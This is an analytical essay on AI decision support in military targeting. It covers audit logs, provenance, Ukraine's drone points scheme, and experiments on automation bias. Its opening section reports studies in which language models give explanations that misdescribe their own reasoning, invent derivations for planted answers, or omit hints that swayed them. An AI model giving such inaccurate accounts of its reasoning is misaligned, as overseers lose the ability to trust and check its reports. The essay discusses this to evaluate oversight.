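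A model's explanation can sound convincing without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answer to 36 + 59. The model had combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues classify such cases as incomplete explanations that may still be useful once somebody has checked them. They consider it worse when a model adopts an answer planted in the prompt and invents a derivation for it, because the explanation then describes a decision process that never happened.

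The most common test also uses planted answers. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. For hints that appealed to someone else's opinion, the rate across models was 53.9 per cent. A similar hint in a headquarters would be a note in the file saying that the commander already suspects the warehouse.

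These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Exam questions also differ from target folders. Still, an officer cannot assume that a model's reasons are complete when the rates for the models tested range from under half to about nine in ten.

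An officer who reads only a model's final answer can also miss much of what its working contains. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually shorter than the working, which may explain part of the gap.

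An investigator can test the reason a system gives for its recommendation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. Suppose a language model recommends the warehouse and gives the nightly lorry traffic as the decisive reason. The investigator deletes the traffic reports and asks again, which is the kind of counterfactual test that *Position* (2026) describes. If the recommendation stays the same, the traffic was not decisive, and something else, perhaps an old database label, may have affected the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

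Some shortcuts don't appear in the text a model writes, and Barez and colleagues say they can be found only by examining the model's internals. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to do this by comparing the model's changing internal states with the steps it writes down. A military that rents a closed commercial model may not have access to those internal states.

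*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. By that logic, the steps of a long calculation of fuel and flight times deserve more trust than a sentence on why a building looks military, because the model could have reached that conclusion without writing the sentence.

### Old data under a new date

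Even if an officer could see exactly how a model worked, it would still mislead her if she could not see where its inputs came from. The date of a fact can be lost in a few ordinary steps. Suppose an analyst looks at a photograph and records a building in a database as a rocket store. Years later, another system copies the entry and labels it with the date of copying. A language model summarizes the file in a paragraph that leaves out the dates, and a ranking program turns the paragraph into a score. The officer sees "86" beside an address. Every program worked as designed, but she cannot tell that the score is based on an old photograph.

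Copying can also make one source look like several. If an intelligence summary repeats the database entry without citing it, the officer sees two documents that agree and may take the second as confirmation of the first.

When staff moved detections between the older systems by hand, the work was slow, but a person saw the record at each transfer and might have noticed its date. Putting everything on one platform automates the transfers and removes that chance, unless the designers carry the date forward and display it. Even then, staff would not see newer information held in a database that the platform does not reach, as may have happened at Minab.

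Language models can introduce errors as they pass information along. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Bentley, a specialist, said that AI models occasionally "flip a digit around". Changing the third decimal place of a latitude by one moves a point about 110 metres. Amaral, another specialist in the article, said it was difficult to tell whether the school strike was an AI error without knowing what intelligence had gone into the system. An investigator with full security clearance would face the same difficulty if nobody had kept the inputs.

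This kind of opacity is easier to fix than the first, because people can record dates and origins without understanding neural networks any better. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven's image recognition, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure helps later readers only if it stays attached when the product moves to another system.

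### What the military could not say about a strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three US service members in Jordan. *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (The National, 2024) reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing beside it. The US military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

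Journalists from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked the military whether AI had caused the error. They made a press inquiry, not a formal request for records, and published the answer on 10 March 2026. A Central Command spokesperson told them there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then added, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

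Airwars calls the two answers apparently contradictory. They are compatible if "no indication" means only that the investigators came across no mention of AI. But then the first answer is little evidence that AI was not used, because investigators who never ask about software will find no indication of it even if someone used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says these have not so far examined the technology behind the choice of target.

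Later retellings have broadened the admission. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes of "strikes" in the plural and says the department found it impossible to determine whether AI was used, but the quoted reply concerns one strike. The reply is still strange, because Moore's figure matches the total for the whole night, so her description seems to include al-Qaim. She may have been speaking loosely, and an algorithm's help in narrowing down a list of targets does not prove that it picked this one.

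Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that the answer implied the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments. Her inference goes further than the evidence, because the same reply says that no errors were found in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate, so investigators must have had something to examine. The files may have had no entry for the software used, or the spokesperson may not have searched them properly. Even on the mildest of these explanations, investigators could not have considered whether an analyst had trusted a wrong detection, because they did not know whether there had been one.

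Pentagon documents have called for traceability for years. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* proposed auditable methods, data sources and documentation for all military AI. The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. But the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. U.S. Army guidance (2025) comes closer to what an investigator needs because it orders the owners of AI systems to keep users' prompts and AI-generated content as official records. However, it applies to Army organisations, and Central Command is a joint command of all the services.

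### Running the recommendation again

If a force does keep the records, software has an advantage over a human analyst, because an investigator can run it again. In his tests, Young fixed the settings that govern randomness, changed one thing in the prompt and checked whether the answer changed. An analyst can't judge a target again as if he had never read a particular report. The investigator can interview him, but he may have forgotten his reasons or come up with better ones since.

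Human targeting has a poor enough record to give this argument weight. In May 2023 an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hasan Masto instead of the intended target. Task & Purpose reports that the inquiry involved more than 40 interviews and site visits to Iraq and Jordan, and finished about five months after the head of Central Command ordered it. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war since 2014. It found that the intelligence was deeply flawed throughout and that none of the records included a finding of wrongdoing.

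Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, defends the human process for a different reason. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for the article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. A planner who objected can also tell an investigator so. But Clark's point is mainly about catching mistakes before a strike, while replay helps to diagnose them afterwards, so a military could reasonably want both human checks and replay.

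Replay works only if the investigator has the same version of the model, the same instructions and settings, and the inputs as they stood at the time. If staff have since corrected the database, or the company has replaced the model, she will be testing something else. Some models also give different answers on repeated runs, in which case she can report only how often the recommendation appears.

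### Five inputs and six log entries

Suppose the commander approved the strike on the warehouse, and it killed patients in the clinic upstairs. The system had scored the building 86 out of 100, and staff put forward any site that scored more than 70 (these figures are invented). An investigator has all five inputs and reruns the ranking, leaving out a different one each time.

| Input | Age at the time of the strike | Score without it |
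|---|---|---|
| Drone video with lorries labelled as rocket carriers | 1 day | 74 |
| Machine translation of an intercepted call | 3 days | 82 |
| Satellite image of the yard | 9 days | 80 |
| Database entry: "rocket store" | 4 years | 83 |
| Intelligence summary that calls the building a rocket store | 2 weeks | 83 |

The score stays above 70 whenever the investigator removes a single input, so no one input seems to have been decisive. But the log also records where each input came from, and it shows that the writer of the summary relied on the database entry. The investigator therefore removes the summary and the entry together, and the score falls to 41. She could not have known from the scores alone which inputs to remove together. The system had in effect counted a four-year-old label twice, and without that label nobody would have nominated the warehouse.

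The rerun explains the recommendation. To judge the approval, she also needs to know what the commander saw and did.

| Log entry | What it contains here | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A version installed six days earlier | Would the same software give the same result, or did an update change it? |
| Dates and origins of inputs | The ages above, and the link between the entry and the summary | Did old or duplicated information carry the score? |
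| Confidence shown | "86", in green, with no range | Did the screen give her any reason to doubt? |
| Alternatives shown | Two other depots, at 84 and 79, both far from houses | Did she know of a safer way to achieve the same aim? |
| Time spent | Folder open for four minutes, drone video never opened | Did she use the means she had of checking? |
| Reason given | The system's text and the commander's own note | What did she believe when she approved the strike? |

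Several 2026 bills in Congress would require the Pentagon to keep this kind of material. Senator Mark Kelly's would require it to retain records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's calls for documentation and audits of high-consequence uses of AI. Just Security found that the proposals give comparatively little guidance on what information is needed to reconstruct a decision. If the law only requires a force to keep records, the force could end up with just the score, the commander's name and the time of approval. An investigator could not use those to answer any of the questions in the table.

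Even the full log does not prove that an officer considered the evidence. It can show that a folder was open for four minutes, but the reader may have been on the telephone. A commander in a hurry can also paste the system's explanation into the field meant for her own. This is a reason to store both texts, so that an investigator can compare them. If they match word for word, her explanation is poor evidence that she formed her own judgement.

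This log contains no record of the clinic. Replay can show that the system recommended the warehouse without any information about the upper floor, but not whether someone should have looked for that information.

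## Do game-like screens and points make killing easier?

A commander who approves a strike in four minutes without opening the video may be careless or short of time. Critics suggest that the screen can also make such a decision feel like a move in a game, which they call the gamification of war. Gamification ordinarily means using game elements outside games. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, argues that armed forces long limited it to recruitment and training, and that Ukraine has brought it into combat.

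People use "gamification" to mean controls and displays borrowed from video games, workflows that reduce a strike to a few clicks, or points and prizes for hitting targets. A game-like display could make a victim seem unreal, while a workflow of a few clicks could make killing feel like office work. Points give soldiers an additional reason to hit targets, whatever the screen looks like.

### Puzzle tiles and target cards

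A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft that carries explosives into its target. Its pilot sees through the drone's camera and steers with a handheld controller, much like someone playing a shooting game. Al-Majdalani describes an actual game that carries out attacks, though not lethal ones. In Play for Ukraine, a version of the number puzzle 2048, players slide tiles while the code sends traffic to Russian websites to overload them.

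He also describes eVorog, a chatbot through which Ukrainians report Russian troop movements. Once validated, the reports go into DELTA, the military's shared digital map, and may lead to an artillery strike. The person who sent the report sees none of this on the phone. An interface can therefore hide the consequences of a click even if it doesn't look like a game.

At a Palantir conference in March 2026, the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley publicly demonstrated how a Maven user clicks on a detected object and turns it into a target. "Left click, right click, left click," he said, according to *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*. He added that these steps used to take hours.

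AIChief's *Palantir's Maven*, a summary of an article in The Verge, calls the software a kanban board for killing. Factories and software companies use kanban boards to track work such as orders and repairs. Each task is a card that workers move from column to column until the task is done. The demonstration resembles such a board more than a video game, because Maven's workflow has no score and no opponent on the screen.

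Stanley's clicks show that a strike now needs little manual work, but they don't show how long anyone thinks between clicks. One of the columns may include a lawyer's review that takes an hour. But the software can also shorten the process. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports, based on conversations with Palantir in May 2026, that parts of the platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information on a phone or tablet, whose screen has little room for the images and reports behind a target.

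### How Ukraine prices a target

The best-known reward scheme is Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, also called ePoints. Mills's *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine* dates the first version to soon after the Russian invasion of 2022. The current version began in August 2025, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*.

After a strike, the unit uploads its footage to DELTA. Specialists at Brave1, the government agency that connects troops with arms makers, check it. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In one case, one video came from the attacking drone and the other from a surveillance drone that filmed the body. Once Brave1 confirms the hit, the unit receives points to spend on Brave1 Market, an online shop that sells drones, electronic-warfare equipment and ground robots. The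 first delivery under the new version took six days from order to front line.

Verkkouutiset's *Ukraina muutti droonitaistelun peliksi*, a Finnish account of a report in the Telegraph, gives these values.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Wounding a Russian soldier | 8 |
| Killing a Russian soldier | 12 |
| Hitting an enemy drone pilot | 25 |
| Hitting a tank | 40 |
| Hitting a rocket launcher | 50 |
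| Hitting a helicopter | 100 |
| Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone | 120 |

Other reports give different values for tanks. A commander's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives only eight points for destroying a tank, while Mills gives 20 for damaging one. The Washington Post says the values are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which differences are mistakes and which reflect changes in the values.

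The government changes the point values to steer its units. The reward for killing a soldier rose from two points to six and then to twelve. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Post that this was because Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and sent in small groups of infantry instead. The reward for a tank fell as drones made tanks easier to hit. Captures became ten times more valuable when Ukraine needed prisoners to exchange. Bondarenko (2026) reports in *В пять раз больше мотивации* that in December 2026 air-defence units began to earn five times as many points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones as for ordinary Shahed drones.

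By April 2026, 95 per cent of drone units had signed up and the scheme had delivered 181,000 items that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated* reports that orders total more than 20 billion hryvnias and that snipers and mobile air-defence crews can now earn points too.

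Officials discuss the scheme in terms of motivation. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," said Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran it and later served as defence minister until July 2026. The cabinet agrees the values, and *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* quotes Fedorov as saying officials were now "pretty much emotionless" about setting them.

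Soldiers' accounts are more mixed. An officer of the 59th Brigade, which was then ranked eighth, told the Telegraph that a high ranking attracts recruits. Artem Bielenkov, chief of staff of the 412th Brigade, praised the scheme but warned that soldiers have tasks to carry out and should not only chase points. He said the table sometimes measures how intensely a unit fights rather than how effectively.

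### Why a score might weaken restraint

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the processes by which people do harm without feeling that they violate their own standards. In his account, most people refrain from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. They can avoid this if they give the act a harmless name, see someone else as responsible, lose sight of the effects or think of the victim as less than human.

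Military language has many euphemisms for attacking. Stanley spoke of "actioning" a target, and Lyngaas reports that the retired general Michael Kurilla said the system he built at Central Command could "dynamically prosecute" more than a thousand targets a day. But soldiers used such words long before AI, so the vocabulary is weak evidence against the software.

Bandura called it displacement of responsibility when a person holds an authority responsible for the act, as an officer might hold a superior who demanded more targets. He called it diffusion when many people each do a small part and none feels responsible for the result. In the warehouse case, the analyst only confirmed a label, the lawyer only gave advice, and the commander only approved what both had checked. It takes separate experiments to show whether people feel less responsible when a machine advises them.

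*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) builds its argument about data and dehumanisation on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman named three conditions: an authority approves the violence, the work becomes a routine that leaves few moments for doubt, and the killers stop seeing their victims as human. Renic and Schwarz add that when a system sorts people into fixed categories, it leaves out the individual differences that might have shown an attack to be wrong.

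Their examples long predate AI. In the Boer War, British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's staff tracked the war by body count, and American troops came to treat almost anyone in local dress as a possible enemy. A source in American intelligence said that in the later drone programme, each person analysts tracked was "just a 'selector'", a term for an identifier such as a phone number, and that staff eventually stopped using the person's name.

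Renic and Schwarz wrote about autonomous weapons, but in Tank, Schwarz applies the argument to decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which she says "marginalise human agency" and put speed and scale first. The argument plausibly extends to Lavender, because a score leaves out whatever the program did not measure. If a teacher's phone records resemble a courier's, an officer who sees only a score of "86" is not prompted to ask what the man does for a living, and could mistake him for a courier without hating or despising anyone.

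The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Renic and Schwarz chose episodes in which systematic killing went badly. Armies also systematise restraint, for example through no-strike lists and fixed limits on civilian harm. Renic and Schwarz accept this and object only to "intensified" systems in which calculation and classification for the sake of killing become paramount. It is hard to judge in advance when a given system will reach that point.

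Defenders of the technology point out that angry and frightened soldiers commit atrocities too. Renic and Schwarz answer that removing passion leaves the cold kind of violence, in which people kill because a procedure requires it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), objects that autonomous weapons decide nothing and merely execute targeting rules that humans gave them. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because engineers train such systems on data and cannot write out every rule. Heller's point also applies to decision support, where if commanders choose the cut-off that puts a teacher on a list, they have done part of the dehumanising themselves.

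Both sides also need to separate killing from wrongful killing. The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, and an army at war has reason to want its troops to do so without long hesitation. A screen that makes it easier to fire at an armed soldier may work as its buyers intended. The moral complaint is much stronger if the screen also makes people less careful about civilians, the wounded or people trying to surrender.

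### Distance is not the same as invisibility

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the classic experiments on distance, which were unrelated to war. He told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran several versions with 40 volunteers each. When the man was out of sight in another room and could only pound on the wall, 65 per cent of volunteers went on to the maximum of 450 volts. That fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room and to 30 per cent when the volunteer had to press the man's hand onto a metal plate.

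Milgram's results support the idea that people harm others more readily from further away. However, he varied how well the volunteers could see, hear and touch the victim, and kept them within a few metres of him in every version. In war, a killer who is further away doesn't always see less of the victim. An artillery crew a few kilometres from its target may see nothing of the people it hits, while a drone pilot on another continent may watch one man for days.

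Defenders of drones answer the charge of gamification by pointing out that a camera can show a victim for longer and in more detail than a gunsight. But seeing a person clearly does not guarantee restraint. The Washington Post describes footage from April 2026 in which a Ukrainian drone dived at a Russian soldier in a field. He noticed it only at the last moment, threw his hands above his head and began to run, and the video cut out. A surveillance drone then zoomed in on his apparently lifeless face. The pilot could see the man's panic, though perhaps too late to turn away. Such a close view might have made a pilot hesitate, but the unit also used the footage as proof of the strike when it claimed points.

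### What happened to the "PlayStation mentality"

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, examined targeted killings by drone in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). He warned that crews who worked thousands of miles from the battlefield, entirely through screens and audio feeds, risked developing a "Playstation" mentality to killing. Few data on drone crews existed at the time.

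Later research found a good deal of guilt and distress among drone crews, which one would not expect if they had come to see their work as a game. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, describes intrusive memories of strike footage, emotional numbing and moral injury. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after a person has done, or failed to prevent, something that violates deeply held values. Crews often work 12-hour shifts for weeks or months, and some repeatedly review footage of their own strikes.

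Rates of diagnosed illness among drone crews are moderate. The review cites a study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) within 24 months, and compares this with 10 to 18 per cent among deployed combat troops. Xue and colleagues also write that drone crews suffer PTSD at rates comparable to, and sometimes higher than, those of certain combat troops, which is hard to reconcile with Nelson's figure.

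A smaller study, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), found less distress. The researchers gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the thresholds for a diagnosis. But the average can be low even if a few people are seriously ill, and a disorder that affects one person in twenty would affect only about two in a group of 41. The researchers also worked for the Israeli air force and the military medical corps, and operators may be reluctant to admit symptoms to their employer.

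Even a precise rate of PTSD would be a poor measure of how seriously crews take killing. The standard diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and a remote pilot often does not qualify, however much guilt he feels. Xue and colleagues mention this, along with stigma and protection from the dangers of the front, as possible reasons for the lower rate. A low rate could therefore mean that crews are detached, that they are safe, or that they suffer in ways the PTSD diagnosis does not cover.

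Comparing drone crews with each other is more informative, because they look at similar screens at a similar distance. According to the same review, crews who carry out strikes report more guilt, shame and brooding afterwards than crews who only watch, although some of this evidence is preliminary and rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. If the screen had turned killing into a game, carrying out a strike should have made little difference to how they felt.

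This is strong evidence against the claim that drone crews in general feel nothing. Screens could still make crews more willing to kill, because a person can kill readily in the moment and suffer for it years later. To find out, researchers would need data on strikes that crews declined to carry out, which the health studies do not measure.

Alston's worry may apply better to people who approve policy or targets than to drone pilots. President Obama, who approved policy but did not fly drones, said of the American drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind everyone involved that it was not target practice. Renic and Schwarz quote this as evidence of moral slippage. An officer who approves targets in Maven is closer to Obama's position than to a pilot's, because she may see a card, a score and a rooftop, and never watch anyone who lives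 there.

### Do points change whom soldiers kill?

According to Ukraine's figures for its points scheme, drones hit about 820,000 targets in 2025, including 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded (hi-tech.ua, *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*). For 2026, the defence ministry claims more than two million hits by 19 November, including more than 320,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). On these figures, the monthly average of soldiers hit rose from 20,000 to about 30,000 after the government doubled the points awarded for soldiers in the autumn of 2025.

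The points may have contributed, but the totals can't isolate their effect. Russia was sending in more small infantry groups at the same time, and The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less natural cover. The totals also depend on hits being filmed and submitted. A higher reward gives units more reason to submit videos, so the count could rise even if deaths did not.

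Soldiers' share of all hits fell from 29 per cent in 2025 to about 16 per cent in 2026. That seems surprising if points had mainly led pilots to target soldiers instead of equipment. But the government was adding new kinds of target in the same period, which would lower soldiers' share whatever the pilots preferred.

Some evidence suggests that units compete for kills. In *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare*, a Ukrainian team launches drones at two Russian soldiers while other teams nearby send up their own to compete for the same kill. Al-Majdalani expects this kind of waste, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A crew that wants points may hit a valuable target that another crew has already disabled, and neglect reconnaissance or resupply because they earn few points.

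The scheme's defenders can point to the opposite effect. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said that the rewards push units to go after harder-to-reach targets, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania ha repartido 181.000 drones y robots*. The government has also responded to gaps in what it rewards by giving points, since December 2025, for evacuating wounded soldiers with ground robots. Al-Majdalani writes that this earns more than hitting an infantry position.

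Points might even save enemy lives, because crews also earn them for captures. At the point values in the table, a crew that would kill a soldier half the time earns an average of 6 points by attacking him. It would average the same from attempting a capture with only a 5 per cent chance of success, if it ignores the extra time and risk. The reward for captures was set high because Ukraine needed prisoners to trade, and the government could lower it when that need passes. The 2025 totals that hi-tech.ua reports do not give the number of captures, so it is unclear how many lives the incentive has saved.

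In the same table, a dead soldier is worth four points more than a wounded one. This is worrying because it gives a crew that has wounded a man a small incentive to strike again. The law of war forbids attacking someone whose wounds have put him out of the fight. None of the published accounts covers whether Brave1 withholds points for such a strike, although its specialists have the footage and could identify such strikes in many cases.

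Murphy, a political scientist writing in the journal International Politics in 2026, thinks that talk of gamification misses the purpose of the scheme. He describes it as a way to get equipment quickly to units that need it in a war of attrition, but accepts that it still raises moral, psychological and legal questions. Units can indeed order what they need without waiting for a central office. But Ukraine could run the same shop by giving each unit a budget that doesn't depend on kills. It chose to tie budgets to verified kills, and its officials say they adjust the point values to change what soldiers want to do.

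Sir Rich Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, visited a Ukrainian drone headquarters in the summer of 2026. A large screen showed a running total of Russians killed, which rose by eight in the two hours he was there. Parker (2026) reports in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’* that he admired the troops but felt uncomfortable with what he saw.

A running total of the dead and President Zelensky's statement in January 2026 that the optimal level of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month both recall the body counts of the Vietnam War. Ukraine's count is harder to inflate, because officials outside the unit check two videos of each hit. Video shows that someone was hit more reliably than it shows who he was, so this safeguard works best near the front, where few civilians remain. It also doesn't show whether the deaths are bringing victory closer. Michael Kofman,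 an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that killing Russian infantry would not be enough to win the war.

### The missing test of targeting screens

None of these studies tested an AI targeting interface. Milgram's volunteers pressed switches on a fake shock machine, and drone crews in the health surveys reported how they felt after watching people on video. Ukraine's figures come from pilots who earn points, which Maven users are not known to do. People who argue that a ranked card makes an officer more willing to approve a strike are therefore reasoning by analogy, and so are those who reply that better images will make her more careful.

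Researchers could test whether game-like screens make killing easier by giving trained targeting officers the same target folders in one of two layouts. One group would see a ranked card with a score and an approve button, and the other would see recent video of the site before the button appeared. Some folders would contain evidence of civilians, such as people queuing at a clinic door. Both groups would need the same time for each target, because haste could otherwise explain a difference in approvals. If the officers who saw cards then approved more of the folders with evidence of civilians, the layout would be a likely cause.

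## Do officers accept what the machine recommends?

Requiring an officer's approval protects civilians only if she rejects bad recommendations, and it helps her own side only if she accepts good ones. She may show automation bias, which means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, or algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is correct or known to be reliable.

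Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. The commander makes the first kind if she approves the strike because the system wrongly labels the warehouse a rocket store, and the second if, because no warning appeared on her screen, she never asks who rents the upper floor. Officers in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name risked errors of commission, while staff at Central Command who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before Minab risked errors of omission.

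Distrust of a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. If so, deferring to the computer would have prevented the attack. Telling officers to be more sceptical of machines would therefore prevent some wrongful strikes and cause others.

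### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with respondents to a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that two of the researchers had run in 2022, using only the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

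Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds a teammate then offered a second opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They varied at random whether the advice was right.

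The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result with AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

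The percentages in the first row are low partly because the researchers counted rounds in which the AI's advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times in 516 rounds, and the public did so 143 times in 1,592. Those totals match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. The adjusted figures use only the rounds with wrong advice, 870 for the two groups together, and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Both rates roughly double, and the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's.

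The same problem makes the figures on algorithm aversion hard to interpret. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed her answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer seems to have counted as rejecting correct advice. If half the advice was right, cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and by the published count they "rejected" it in 229 of these, or 89 per cent. That rate is implausible for people who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the later rounds, correct advice contradicted them in only about 59 of the 258, and they kept their own answers in about 30 of those.

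Cadets may therefore have resisted about half of the correct advice that would have improved their answers, but this estimate rests on few rounds and a guess about the cadets' accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The finding that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms is much less secure than the one on automation bias.

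It is unclear why the cadets showed less automation bias than the public. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what they would have scored by guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not explain it. Knowledge of AI made no measurable difference to the error rate either. Kahn and colleagues favour military education and training with AI as the explanation, but say they cannot prove it.

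The two surveys were three years apart, and the researchers accept that people had more contact with AI tools by 2025. The cadets were students in their early twenties, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Participants got a second chance to answer only when a teammate had given advice, so the experiment could not test for errors of omission, such as failing to notice that a system had not warned them.

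### When there is nothing to check

Civilians in an earlier drone experiment deferred to a machine far more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change her answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

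The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

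These rates can't be compared directly with those from West Point, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine contradicted the person. By a rough conversion, wrong AI advice made the cadets abandon about one correct answer in ten, assuming their first answers were as accurate as in practice. For the public, the figure would be about a third, or less if their accuracy had improved since practice. Both figures are well below the rates in the drone experiment.

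One likely reason is that the West Point participants could check the advice. They had a guide to the wings and tail, whereas the drone participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. The drone participants could study the returned image for as long as they liked, but it did not contain the answer. Deferring was defensible in their position because they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100, nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, and the robot seemed to be a competent second observer.

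The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that being able to check makes people resist bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military identification, and they did not recruit soldiers. But if the explanation is right, more time helps an officer only if her folder contains something to examine. If it contains only a name and a score, she may judge little better in ten minutes than in 20 seconds.

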